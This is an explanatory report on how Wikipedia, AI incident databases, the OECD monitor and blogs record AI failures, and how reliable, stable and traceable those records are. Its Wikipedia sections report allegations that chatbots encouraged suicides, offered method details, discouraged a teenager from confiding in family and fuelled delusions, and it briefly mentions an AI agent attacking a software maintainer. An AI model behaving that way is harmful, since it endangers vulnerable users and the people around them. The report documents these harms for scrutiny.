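# How Wikipedia, community databases and blogs record AI failures, and how reliable the records are

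## What the public records of AI failures are and who keeps them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or nearly does. The system may be a self-driving car, a chatbot or a face-matching program, and the harm may be an injury, a wrongful arrest or a loss of money. US law requires airlines to report accidents to a government agency, which keeps a file on them, but no comparable requirement covers AI as a whole. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that the few laws requiring companies to report AI incidents apply to narrow groups of systems and do not require anyone to publish the reports. The records available to the public therefore come mostly from Wikipedia editors, contributors to incident databases, bloggers, and one intergovernmental body that uses software to sort news stories.

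A case from Australia illustrates the basic terms. In August 2026 the broadcaster ABC published an article about a patient who had agreed to let an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes, transcribe her first visit to a urologist. The scribe added a false statement that she used psychedelic mushrooms. That event is the incident, and ABC's article is a report, meaning a single source document. A court filing or a police statement would also count as a report. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive, then wrote an incident record, their own short account of the event with a number, a title, a date and tags. The archive's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, lists it as Incident 1695, with the word "reportedly" in its title. An incident record can draw on one report or many.

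A hazard is a danger that has not yet led to an incident. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned that debt collectors increasingly use AI to estimate whether people will pay, which could lead to discrimination and wrong decisions. The warning described no victim, so it is listed as a hazard in the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (OECD AIM), a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy states. AIID editors call much the same thing an "issue".

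The keepers of these records define "incident" differently. AIID editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which AI played a part, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The OECD requires actual harm, which can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions with that of the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, whose definition includes sudden public events that cause or might cause harm. The choice of definition changes how many incidents are counted. If a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the victim's transfer, the event is an incident under the AIID's definition, because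 it is a near harm, but at most a hazard under the OECD's.

### Who runs the records, who pays and how large they are

Volunteers write Wikipedia, and the Wikimedia Foundation, an American non-profit, runs its servers, funded largely by readers' donations. The English edition has more than seven million articles, and only a tiny fraction are about AI failures. Wikipedia doesn't keep a numbered list of incidents. A widely covered event may have its own article, while a lesser one gets a sentence in the company's article or a row in a list. Almost anyone can edit the text, and the change appears immediately, before other editors debate it.

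Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and an editor decides what to do with it. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit set up for the purpose, runs the database with support from engineers at the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-testing organisation UL Research Institutes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database in spring 2026, and by September the numbering had passed 1,690. Calling it a "community database" is slightly generous, because more than half of the submissions are credited to one man, the lead editor Daniel Atherton. The database's *About* page credits him with 3,336 report contributions, while Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions in total, from 123 named contributors and an unknown number of anonymous ones.

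In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026), writing as executive director of the AI Incident Database (AIID), said that it had always run on a tight budget and that its traffic in December 2025 had exceeded the free capacity of its servers. He does not expect charitable foundations to pay for upkeep, so he proposed sponsorship by firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services. Sponsors would get early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. These firms make money from concern about AI risk, so they have some interest in the database listing many incidents.

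Charlie Pownall founded the AIAAIC Repository in 2019, according to beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, whose title spells out the acronym. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* records that the repository began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and grew into an open collection independent of government and industry. Its core is a public spreadsheet. The public can propose entries through AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check each proposal against the repository's criteria. Its funding is less clear. The front page of a 2024 copy of the spreadsheet invited volunteers and partners and reserved some data for premium members, but did not name a funder.

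Its size is also a little uncertain. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives a total of 1,420 entries for September 2024, made up of 1,009 incidents and 411 issues. But *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), published in July 2024, already gave a figure of more than 1,500.

OECD AIM is far larger because software adds the entries. An OECD expert group develops the monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. In early November 2026 the site showed about 18,712 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 in the spring.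 These entries reflect media coverage, as the site's subtitle, "automated media discourse monitor", indicates.

AIM adds many events missing from the two edited databases, but far fewer than its front-page total suggests. That total does not mean that AIM has ten times the AIID's coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the three collections in September 2026, used language models to discard AIM stories without actual harm, and merged entries about the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AIID and the AIAAIC Repository together accounted for 2,872 of them, and AIM supplied the other 6,129.

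Blogs and small trackers have no common register, and nobody knows how many there are. Some are journalistic running lists. *AI Gone Wrong* (Mousicos, 2023), on the technology site Tech.co, collects chatbot blunders and similar errors, and was still being updated in October 2026. Others reprocess an existing database. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosts an AI Incident Tracker that uses incidents from the AIID. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language-model system built and run by the company Arcola AI rates the severity of each incident across 13 categories of harm. Sometimes the person affected writes the record, as a software maintainer did on his blog after an AI agent attacked him. The owner of such a blog usually pays for it, edits it and can take it down.

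### How the AI Incident Database began

The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) took their model from aviation. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* classes a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out as an incident, because it temporarily raises the risk of disaster, and a fire that burns crew members as an accident. American aviation authorities archive both kinds of event along with flight data and expert investigations, and the founders partly attribute an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to this practice. They hoped a shared record of AI failures would likewise stop engineers from repeating them. A second model was computer security's Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives every publicly known software flaw an identifier that anyone can cite.

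The AI Incident Database (AIID) borrowed only partly from aviation. Its "incidents" include what aviation would split into incidents and accidents. More importantly, no law compelled AI companies to hand over logs or admit investigators, so the founders had to start from what the press had already printed. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the procedure. Two researchers, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, had put together lists of links. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, searched Google for keywords taken from those links, opened the promising results on the first three pages and added the relevant ones. He left out hypothetical or academic cases and those that had caused no real harm.

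This was a sensible way to fill an empty database, but it meant that Google's rankings shaped the early collection. An event on the fourth page of results was unlikely to be included, however much harm it had done.

The AIID launched publicly in November 2020 through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups. The Partnership's announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, thanks several people for contributing their informal lists to the first dataset, including Charlie Pownall, the founder of AIAAIC. The MIT tracker reprocesses AIID entries, and AIM and the AIID draw on many of the same newspapers. Because of this overlap, an event that appears in all four records may still come from only one journalist's account.

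### Six filters between an event and a database

Mengesha and colleagues, who include the AIID's director Sean McGregor, describe how incidents reach a public database as a funnel with six filters. In an invented case that illustrates the filters, Ana applies to rent a flat in Porto. The letting agency's AI screening program confuses her with another woman of the same name whom a court once evicted, and the agency turns Ana down.

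1. Detection: the harm has to be noticeable. Ana receives a polite refusal. Most applicants would assume that somebody else had offered more, and the matter would end there. She telephones to ask why, and a clerk mentions the eviction.
2. Attribution: someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. The clerk calls it a mistake in her file. Ana learns only after a second call that a program made the match.
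3. Recording: a record has to come into being and survive. Ana has an email from the clerk. The program's own log sits with the company that sold it, which deletes such data after 90 days.
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who will report it. Ana takes the email to a tenants' association, and its lawyer rings a local newspaper. Had the agency offered her another flat in return for her silence, the trail would stop here.
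5. Capture: the database has to pick the report up. The article is in Portuguese. For the AIID, a contributor must come across it and submit it. For AIM, the news service must tag it as a story about AI, which is less likely if the reporter wrote only of "the agency's computer".
6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition. An AIID editor asks whether Ana would probably have lost the flat without the program, and whether a program that compares names counts as AI in the first place.

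Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at these stages multiply. They give no figure for how many events each filter removes, so the following numbers are only illustrative. If half of all cases like Ana's got through each filter, one in 64 would reach the database. If nine in ten cases of a more conspicuous failure, such as a robotaxi crash on a busy street, got through each filter, about 53 in 100 would reach it. Even if the two kinds of harm were equally common, the database would then show 34 crashes for every mistaken refusal.

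The funnel fits Wikipedia and blogs less exactly. Wikipedia also requires that independent publications have covered the subject in some depth. A victim who blogs does not need a newspaper to report the failure, but the first three filters still apply. Ana, for example, could not have written a post about a program she had never heard of.

### Four tests of a record

How far anyone can rely on an entry depends on its accuracy, its coverage, its stability and its traceability.

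For an entry to be accurate, it must match its sources and the sources must be right. The AIID's editors vouch only for the match. Atherton and McGregor state that the database records publicly documented allegations and that its editors do not rule on every factual claim. "Reportedly" in the title of Incident 1695 therefore means only that sources reported the claim. The OECD likewise says that it does not independently check the news stories in AIM.

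The AIID's founders advised readers from the start to treat it as a sample of "public incidents" and not of everything that goes wrong. Gaps in coverage matter most when someone infers a trend from the totals. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted just over 750 incidents, and the number had nearly doubled by spring 2026. That rise could come from more harm per use of AI, wider use of AI at the same level of danger, or more eager reporters and a busier editor. The count alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

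A record is stable if it and the documents it cites will still exist in a few years. Wikipedia editors can vote to delete an article, a newspaper can take down a story that an entry cites, and a database can run out of money for its servers. AIID editors store the full text of each report alongside its link in case the original disappears.

Traceability is whether a reader can get from a claim back to the evidence for it. Wikipedia has footnotes and a public history of every edit, and an AIID record lists its reports. AIM also links to news articles, but a language model writes the summary and the reasons for the label, so a reader has to open the articles to check either one. A severity score in the MIT tracker takes longer to check because the reader must go from the score to the AIID entry and then to the newspaper.

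## Wikipedia's article on deaths linked to chatbots

Wikipedia's article "Deaths linked to chatbots" lists deaths that relatives, police or journalists have connected with chatbots. In early November 2026 it had 28 entries. Sixteen describe suicides and eight describe killings. The other four describe a fall, a drug overdose, an epileptic seizure and a shooting by police. The access dates in the footnotes begin in June 2025, so editors probably started the article that summer.

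Twenty-one of the entries concern people in the United States, two concern people in Canada, and there is one each from Belgium, Britain, India, Lebanon and South Korea. OpenAI's ChatGPT appears in 22 entries, Character.AI in two, and Chai, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and a Meta chatbot in one each. ChatGPT has far more users than most of its rivals, so its share of the list is not evidence that it is more dangerous.

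Eighteen of the entries are for 2025 and only seven are for 2026, but the apparent drop may be due to slow reporting. A girl in Colorado died in November 2023, and the news stories cited for her death are from September and October 2025. The article cited for an Alabama woman who died in June 2025 appeared 13 months later. Editors will probably add more deaths from 2026 as families find chat logs and file lawsuits.

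The word "linked" covers very different cases, so the list is not a record of 28 deaths that chatbots caused. In some cases, a family believes that a chatbot encouraged a suicide. In others, a suspect used one to look something up. Police in Seoul, for example, allege that a woman charged with two murders had asked ChatGPT about the dangers of mixing alcohol with drugs. The argument over the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is mostly about OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about the attacker, whose account it had banned months before the shooting.

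The entries have 51 footnotes, 48 of which cite news reports. The other three cite a newspaper essay by a dead woman's mother, a legal complaint, and a press release from lawyers who are suing OpenAI. All but one of the 51 sources are in English, and none is a coroner's report, a police document or a medical study. Half of the entries mention a lawsuit against an AI company or cite coverage of one, which means that much of the editors' information about these deaths originally came from one side's claims in court.

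### What the sourcing rules let in and keep out

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as it stood in April 2024, allows editors to add only what a reliable source has already published. An editor who adds a claim that others might dispute must cite the source in a footnote. Reliable sources are those with a reputation for checking facts, such as established newspapers, academic journals and university textbooks. Readers must be able to check the claim, so an editor's certainty that it is true is not enough. Editors therefore cannot use an unpublished coroner's file or a chat log that a bereaved father emails to them.

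Editors also exclude most self-published material, including personal blogs, newsletters, social media posts and press releases. They make an exception for established experts writing in their own field, but never for claims about living people. They may also cite what people publish about themselves, as long as it contains no claims about anyone else. The effect can be arbitrary. One entry, on a 29-year-old American woman who had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist", is sourced entirely to her mother's essay in the *New York Times*. If her mother had posted the same essay on a blog, editors would have had no acceptable source for the death.

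Wikipedia bans original research, so editors cannot add conclusions that no published source has drawn. An editor might notice that many of the entries involve long conversations, but could not write that long conversations are dangerous without a source that says so. The rule keeps editors' amateur analysis of the deaths out of the article, but it also makes them depend on reporters for any judgement about cause.

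Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should give each published view space roughly in proportion to its prominence. Where sources disagree, they should say who holds which view. The sources themselves do not have to be neutral, so a one-sided newspaper investigation can still be a good source.

Editors have also argued about particular publications so often that they keep a table of the outcomes. Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, is a summary of those discussions and not a policy. A site's absence from it means only that editors haven't discussed it repeatedly. In the part covering names from U to Z, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/8*, as it stood in June 2025, several technology sites have ratings:

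| Site | Editors' rating |
|---|---|
| *The Verge* | Generally reliable on technology, science and cars |
| *Wired* | Generally reliable on science and technology |
| *VentureBeat* | Generally reliable on business, technology and video games; last discussed in 2015 |
| *Vice*, including Motherboard | No consensus |
| *ZDNet* | Generally reliable until October 2020, generally unreliable since |

*ZDNet* lost its standing after the marketing company Red Ventures bought it. Editors objected that Red Ventures used AI-written content on its sites without being open about it. The same list classifies Wikipedia itself as generally unreliable, because anyone can edit it.

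A rating of "no consensus" leaves whoever is editing to decide whether to use the source. The chatbot article has four citations to one *Vice* story about the Chai app, which a Belgian man had used before his suicide in 2023. One citation supports a *Vice* journalist's own finding that the app still produced harmful answers after its founder had promised improvements.

Editors apply stricter rules to claims about people who are alive or have recently died. They should delete such claims at once, without the usual debate, if the claims are unsourced or poorly sourced, according to the questions and answers on *Talk:Deaths in 2023*. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, gave the reasoning in the title of a 2006 message: "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". Perhaps for similar reasons, 12 of the 16 suicide entries give an age and a nationality or home state but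 no name. The article is inconsistent about this, though, because the entry for a 14-year-old from Florida omits his name but a later passage about a legal settlement includes it.

Editors don't always follow these rules. The entry on a 26-year-old American man describes what ChatGPT told him before he died, and presents this account as fact. Its only footnote is a press release from the lawyers suing on his behalf, which is a self-published source making claims about someone else. Under the verifiability policy, an exceptional claim also needs several high-quality sources. Fourteen of the 28 entries have only one footnote, though editors could reasonably disagree about which deaths involve an exceptional claim.

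### Adam Raine's death in different records

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and in August sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the chatbot gave their son information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got around the chatbot's warnings by pretending to be writing a character, and that the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times. The case is ongoing, and no court has ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

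Wikipedia covers the death in its list of deaths linked to chatbots and in a separate article on the lawsuit. The AI Incident Database (AIID) records it as *Incident 1192* (2025), edited by Daniel Atherton. The OECD's monitor, AIM, has at least two machine-written entries on it: *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) and *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026).

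| Record | Wording on the chatbot's part | What it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's list | Mostly "according to the lawsuit", but also, without attribution, that it "positioned itself as the only one who understood Raine" | Five news reports and the parents' complaint |
| Wikipedia's lawsuit article | "Alleged" in the opening; later, as fact, that his withdrawal from his family "prevented him from receiving proper psychiatric care" | 26 sources, with the complaint cited 12 times |
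| AI Incident Database | "allegedly offered details on suicide methods, validated attempts" | Eight reports, including a statement from OpenAI |
| OECD, August 2025 | "alleging that ChatGPT provided their son with suicide methods" | More than 30 news stories, mostly in Spanish |
| OECD, April 2026 | He died "after ChatGPT provided information and encouragement related to self-harm" | News coverage |

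AIM's software-written summary from August 2025 attributed the claims to the parents. The April 2026 summary presented them as established, although no judge or jury had ruled on them in between. The earlier entry contains a similar error in its explanation of the label. The language model first described ChatGPT's contribution as something the lawsuit "alleges", then wrote in the next sentence that ChatGPT's use had "directly or indirectly led to" harm.

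Atherton's wording in the AIID is the most careful, perhaps too careful. His three-sentence description contains "reportedly" four times and "allegedly" twice. He hedges both the parents' claims about the chatbot, which OpenAI disputes, and the fact that they sued, which anyone can confirm from the court record, so readers can't tell from the adverbs which parts are in doubt. Further down the page, a machine-made classification based on a set of risk categories from MIT lists "AI" as the main cause of the risk, without any qualification.

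The AIID's count of eight reports is also slightly high. Two are the same BBC article at different web addresses, and a *Washington Post* story opens by discussing another family's daughter. AIID editors include OpenAI's statement on mental health lawsuits, but Atherton's description leaves out the company's defence.

Wikipedia's list of deaths linked to chatbots and its article on the parents' lawsuit both set out OpenAI's reply at some length, as the neutrality rule requires. But the lawsuit article cites the parents' complaint far more than any other source. The next most cited, a *New York Times* investigation, is cited five times. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors should base articles mainly on secondary sources, which here would mean reporting by journalists who had examined the claims. In several paragraphs, the editors retell the complaint's account of the conversations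 as plain narrative, although they had the chat logs only as the parents' lawyers presented them.

The article's account of OpenAI's side is also poorly sourced. Five of the article's 26 sources are posts on the social network Bluesky. Four are by Gerrit De Vynck, a *Washington Post* journalist who shared pictures of OpenAI's court filing, and one is by a pseudonymous user. One of De Vynck's posts is cited for OpenAI's contention that people close to Adam had ignored his cries for help. This is a damaging claim about living people, and the policy bars social media posts as sources for such claims. A newspaper report of the filing would have been a better source.

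The wording differs in the same way for the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Relying on one *Wall Street Journal* article, Wikipedia's editors wrote that those conversations "fueled" his paranoid delusions. In the AIID's *Incident 1204*, the chatbot "allegedly" reinforced the delusions. The summary in the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025) states without qualification that the chatbot's responses contributed to his deteriorating mental state.

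A Wikipedia article can also omit an attribution that its source includes. According to the list, the Alabama woman died "after ChatGPT convinced her she was a prophet". The cited news story's headline, which appears in the footnote's web address, ends with "lawsuit alleges". This is worse than a missing footnote because the citation makes the sentence look well supported, and a reader would have to check the source to learn that the family's lawyers made the claim.

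### Editors, companies and the choice of subjects

In 2007, Wikipedia's editors argued over biographies of people known for a single event, according to *BLP, revisited* (2007) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. They were especially concerned about people who had been children at the time, particularly victims of crime. The guideline *Notability (people)* now discourages a separate article on someone known only for a crime or a trial if an existing article can hold the material. Raine's death was not a crime in this sense, but editors have followed similar reasoning by writing about the lawsuit rather than about him. The article is still rather close to a biography, as it includes his date of birth, school, illness and removal from the basketball team.

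Companies have an interest in how these articles read. The Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use require people to disclose when a company pays them to edit, and under Wikipedia's guidelines they should propose changes on an article's discussion page instead of making them directly. Most editors use pseudonyms, so disclosure depends on their honesty. According to Wikipedia's page on independent sources, editors should also rely on publications with no stake in the subject, which makes it harder to use an article for promotion. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case reached the list through reports by Bloomberg, NBC and the *Guardian*. A family without a lawyer often can't count on the press coverage that a large company can.

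Wikipedia's editors are not representative of the public. In 2013, the researchers Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw corrected an earlier survey of editors for uneven response rates and estimated that about 16% of editors were women. This imbalance is relevant to which subjects volunteers choose to write about, though it doesn't prove that any particular article is biased.

Editors of Wikipedia's broader article on AI controversies choose events because people argued about them, even if the harm was slight. The article runs from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016, to software flaws announced in October 2026. It includes a prize at the Colorado State Fair for an AI-generated picture, a McDonald's commercial that viewers disliked and a papal encyclical, but not Raine's death. Because of this choice of subject, the article isn't a summary of harm from AI, and it has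 more about the commercial than about any of the 28 entries on the list of deaths linked to chatbots.

Wikipedia's editors cite AIM as having listed Emily Hart, a fake influencer whom a student created with AI, as an AI incident. Every AIM entry, however, carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the OECD's official views. The editors also cite the AIAAIC Repository in a passage about a company that passed off another project's cloned voices as its own. Anyone who checks AIM or AIAAIC against Wikipedia may therefore mistake a repetition of the same record for independent confirmation.

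### How accurate Wikipedia is

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy dates from 2005, when the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science entries from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. In 42 usable reviews, they found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per entry) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica's publisher rejected the method and the results. The sample included an entry on neural networks, the technique behind modern chatbots, but no entry resembling a list of recent deaths.

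In a 2018 study, the business school researchers Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu looked for political slant instead, comparing nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from the same two encyclopedias. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats, but the gap was smaller for articles that editors had revised many times. This supports the usual defence of Wikipedia, that many readers correct one another's mistakes, but it also suggests that the defence is weaker for obscure articles with few editors.

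None of these studies tested articles about AI failures, and science entries are a poor guide to them. Many people can check the settled facts about a chemical reaction, but only the family, the company and a few reporters may have seen the conversations behind a death. The family and the company are often opponents in court.

Even so, some errors in the chatbot articles are easy to find. At least four of the 51 footnotes to the list's entries have the wrong publication date. In one of them, editors dated a news story to January 2025, although it reports a death that happened in May of that year. In the lawsuit article, editors wrote that ChatGPT had 700 million daily users in September 2025, but OpenAI's figure was for weekly users. The two articles also have dates one day apart for the testimony Raine's father gave to Congress.

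These are clerical mistakes, and anyone who notices them can fix them in a minute. Researchers can also use the page history to see how an article described a death before the company replied. Readers can flag broader faults too. Wikipedia's article on chatbot psychosis, for example, has a banner warning of multiple issues. Readers cannot correct errors in AIM's machine-written summary in the same way.

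*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites critics of AI incident databases who object that press accounts contain too little detail to help developers avoid repeating a mistake. The objection applies at least as strongly to Wikipedia, whose rules forbid editors to investigate for themselves, so they can't add facts that nobody has published. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal thoughts or plans in their conversations with ChatGPT, while the list contains sixteen suicides, all of them cases that a reporter, and usually also a lawyer or the police, took up.

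## How Wikipedia articles are deleted and how their sources disappear

When an administrator deletes a page, the earlier versions in its page history disappear from public view along with the current one. The English Wikipedia has about a thousand administrators, who are editors elected by other editors. Only they can delete a page, read a deleted one or restore it. They delete pages by four main routes, one of which editors added in 2026 to deal with AI-written text.

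| Route | Typical use | Waiting time | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedy deletion | Vandalism, advertising, copied text, unchecked AI text | None | An administrator's refusal |
| Proposed deletion | Articles that nobody is likely to defend | Seven days | Any editor's objection |
| Presumptive removal | Articles by editors with a history of using AI | Five days | An editor who checks the text and takes responsibility for it |
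| Articles for deletion | Disputed cases, mostly about notability | Usually seven days | A decision to keep, merge or redirect |

Most deleted pages are removed through speedy deletion, which Wikipedia's criteria in 2024 reserved mainly for pages with "no practical chance of surviving discussion". In proposed deletion, an editor puts a notice at the top of the article, and anyone can cancel the process by removing the notice. But somebody has to see it in time, and a little-read article about a local AI failure could easily go a week without a visit from anyone willing to defend it.

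Articles for deletion is the public debate. One editor nominates the article and gives a reason, others argue for about a week, and then an administrator reads the arguments and decides. What readers can still see depends on the decision:

- Keep: the article stays as it was. The same happens if the editors can't agree.
- Merge: an editor moves some or all of the text into another article.
- Redirect: the old title now leads to another article, which may cover the subject in a sentence or not at all. The earlier text usually stays in the page history, but an administrator can delete that too.
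- Delete: the article and its discussion page both go. The deletion debate stays public, so readers can find out why editors removed a page that they can no longer read.

The losing side in a deletion discussion can appeal to a separate board, which sometimes restores the article. An outside website, Deletionpedia, automatically collected deleted articles for most of 2008. It came back under new management in 2013 and is now inactive.

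In *Survival of the Notable*, Huq and Ciampaglia (2025) counted 513,712 of these deletion debates up to November 2023. Between 2005 and 2018, some 161,000 people took part, but 1,218 of them cast half the votes. When the first vote was for deletion, the article was deleted in 84.5% of cases. Later voters may be following the first one, or hopeless articles may just attract a quick vote to delete.

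### Which AI failures qualify for their own article

These debates are usually about notability. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, a subject can normally have its own article if reliable, independent sources have covered it in some depth. Events have to meet a stricter test, because newspapers cover many things that are soon forgotten. Editors call this rule "Wikipedia is not a newspaper." In June 2025, for example, an editor nominated an article about private messages between Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, and Donald Trump for deletion, arguing that a day or two of headlines wasn't enough.

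Under Wikipedia's *Notability (events)* guideline, as it stood in May 2024, an event probably qualifies for an article if it has lasting effects or if national or international coverage continues well after the first burst. Most crimes, accidents and deaths don't qualify, however tragic they are. A story that many outlets copy from one another counts as a single source.

The case of the Australian patient whose AI scribe falsely recorded a drug habit would fail this test. Its only source is one broadcaster's article, and reprints of that article would not help. The lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents probably passes, because reporters were still covering it a year later and his father testified to Congress. Under the guideline, an event is likely to be notable if it leads to something of lasting importance, such as a murder that led to an American law.

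Reporters often cover an event because it resembles a famous earlier one, and the guideline tells editors not to treat such coverage as proof that the new event is notable. A separate article is therefore harder to justify for a tenth suicide linked to a chatbot than for the first, although ten deaths are stronger evidence of a problem than one. Editors can still add the tenth to a list, since the notability test applies only to whether a subject gets its own page. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia, but it makes the number of Wikipedia articles a poor measure of how common a kind of AI failure is.

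The guideline also advises editors to wait, because early reports of an event are often wrong. Editors should start with a section in an existing article, and should wait a few days before nominating a new article for deletion. An AI failure may therefore spend its first weeks as a paragraph on the company's page, which also has to cover everything else the company has done.

### The debate over "Inner alignment"

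In June 2025 an editor nominated the Wikipedia article "Inner alignment" for deletion. The term refers to whether the goals an AI system acquires in training match the ones its developers intended. The debate appears in *WikiProject Deletion sorting/Technology*, a page where editors collect open deletion debates about technology. The nominator complained that the article cited two online forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, along with blog posts and LinkedIn, and said they had found no reliable secondary sources in a web search.

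Editors who wanted to keep the article replied that researchers now used the term in peer-reviewed papers and that Google Scholar listed more than 300 results for it. They also argued that a badly sourced article needs better sources, not deletion. One said that AI moves faster than academic publishing, so Wikipedia should allow some articles before full sourcing exists. An opponent answered that this would break Wikipedia's ban on original research. The opponent was right, but the ban means that Wikipedia will be late to cover any new kind of failure.

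The opponents' strongest arguments came from reading the sources. An editor had added three references after a quick library search. One mentioned inner alignment only in a footnote that referred readers elsewhere. Another, a conference paper about AI agents that act in physical or simulated environments, used the phrase in a different sense, for a stage of model training. A long list of search results had made the subject look better covered than it was.

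By the evening of 26 June, five editors had voted to keep the article. Apart from the nominator, two had voted to delete it, one to move it to a drafting area, and one to do either. The tally doesn't settle a debate, because the administrator is supposed to weigh the arguments. Another editor had also noted that one of the five who voted to keep it had made few or no edits on any other subject.

The article lost most of its text before editors had decided whether to delete it. David Gerard, one of the critics, removed many paragraphs that had no source or cited only blogs, preprints and personal websites, leaving three paragraphs and two citations. As long as the page exists, readers can find the removed paragraphs in its history, but few will think to look there.

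This single debate, which was about an idea, can't show how editors treat articles about actual AI failures. But the disagreement over independent sources could well arise there too. One editor discounted a paper because its lead author had been at OpenAI, and people inside AI companies are often the first to know about a failure.

### Which biographies editors nominate for deletion

The best evidence on bias in deletion debates comes from biographies. Huq and Ciampaglia collected 1,975,779 Wikipedia biographies, including 84,366 that editors had nominated for deletion between 2001 and 2023. Women were the subjects of 19.8% of all the biographies but 25.5% of those nominated.

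A simple comparison like this could mislead, because articles about women may be newer or may concern different kinds of people. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here "survival" means going without a nomination. The model estimates a hazard, which is the rate at which editors nominate articles that have survived so far:

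hazard at time *t* = baseline hazard at time *t* × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

Each X is a characteristic of the article or its subject, and each β measures how much it matters. For gender, X is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the estimated β was 0.23. Since exp(0.23) is about 1.26, editors nominated women's biographies at a rate 26% higher than men's. The estimate adjusts for Wikipedia's age when the article was created and for whether the subject was living, recently dead or historical.

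The outcomes of the debates help explain the gap. Editors deleted 46% of the nominated biographies of women and 52% of those of men, and took longer to agree on deleting a woman's. If the women had simply been less notable, one would expect editors to delete more of their biographies, and to agree sooner. Huq and Ciampaglia conclude that editors question women's notability too early, before others have had time to improve the article. That is plausible, but the model doesn't include article length or the subject's profession, so some of the 26% could have other causes.

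Earlier research is mixed. Huq and Ciampaglia cite the sociologist Francesca Tripodi's study of 22,174 biographies nominated for deletion, which also found that editors nominated biographies of women more often and then kept more of them. But they also cite a study of articles of interest mainly to men or to women, whatever their subject, that found no systematic bias in deletion decisions.

When editors merged or redirected a woman's biography, they sent it to a man's biography about 20% of the time, so her name may now lead to a page about him. Fewer than 2% of the men's biographies they merged or redirected went to a woman's.

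Biographies of living people were also nominated for deletion much sooner than those of the dead. The nomination rate was about 68% lower for people who had died recently. This matters for AI failures because the victim of a wrongful arrest or a chatbot's false accusation is usually alive. The study leaves out deletions that bypassed the public debate. It also covers only biographies, so it can't show whether editors nominate articles about fake nude images sooner than articles about robotaxi crashes.

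Readers often can't tell from a deletion debate why an article was deleted. Gao and Ji (2026), in *Who Decides What Stays and Why*, analysed 47,030 debates on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Many people took part, but a few editors made most of the binding decisions, and more than a quarter of the deletions had no explicit reason.

### Rules against AI-written articles

In August 2025 the English Wikipedia's editors extended speedy deletion to AI-written pages that no human had checked. Bogus text now takes almost no time to produce, so removing it has to be fast too, as one editor argued in *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* (2025), a report by the technology news site 404 Media.

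The rule, G15, relies on signs that are hard to dispute. One is a chatbot's message to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", which anyone who had read the text would have removed. Another is a false citation. Slashdot's summary of the 404 Media report gives the example of a computer science article that cites research on beetles. According to Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, vaguer signs such as too much bold type only hint at a possible problem, and G15 doesn't cover them.

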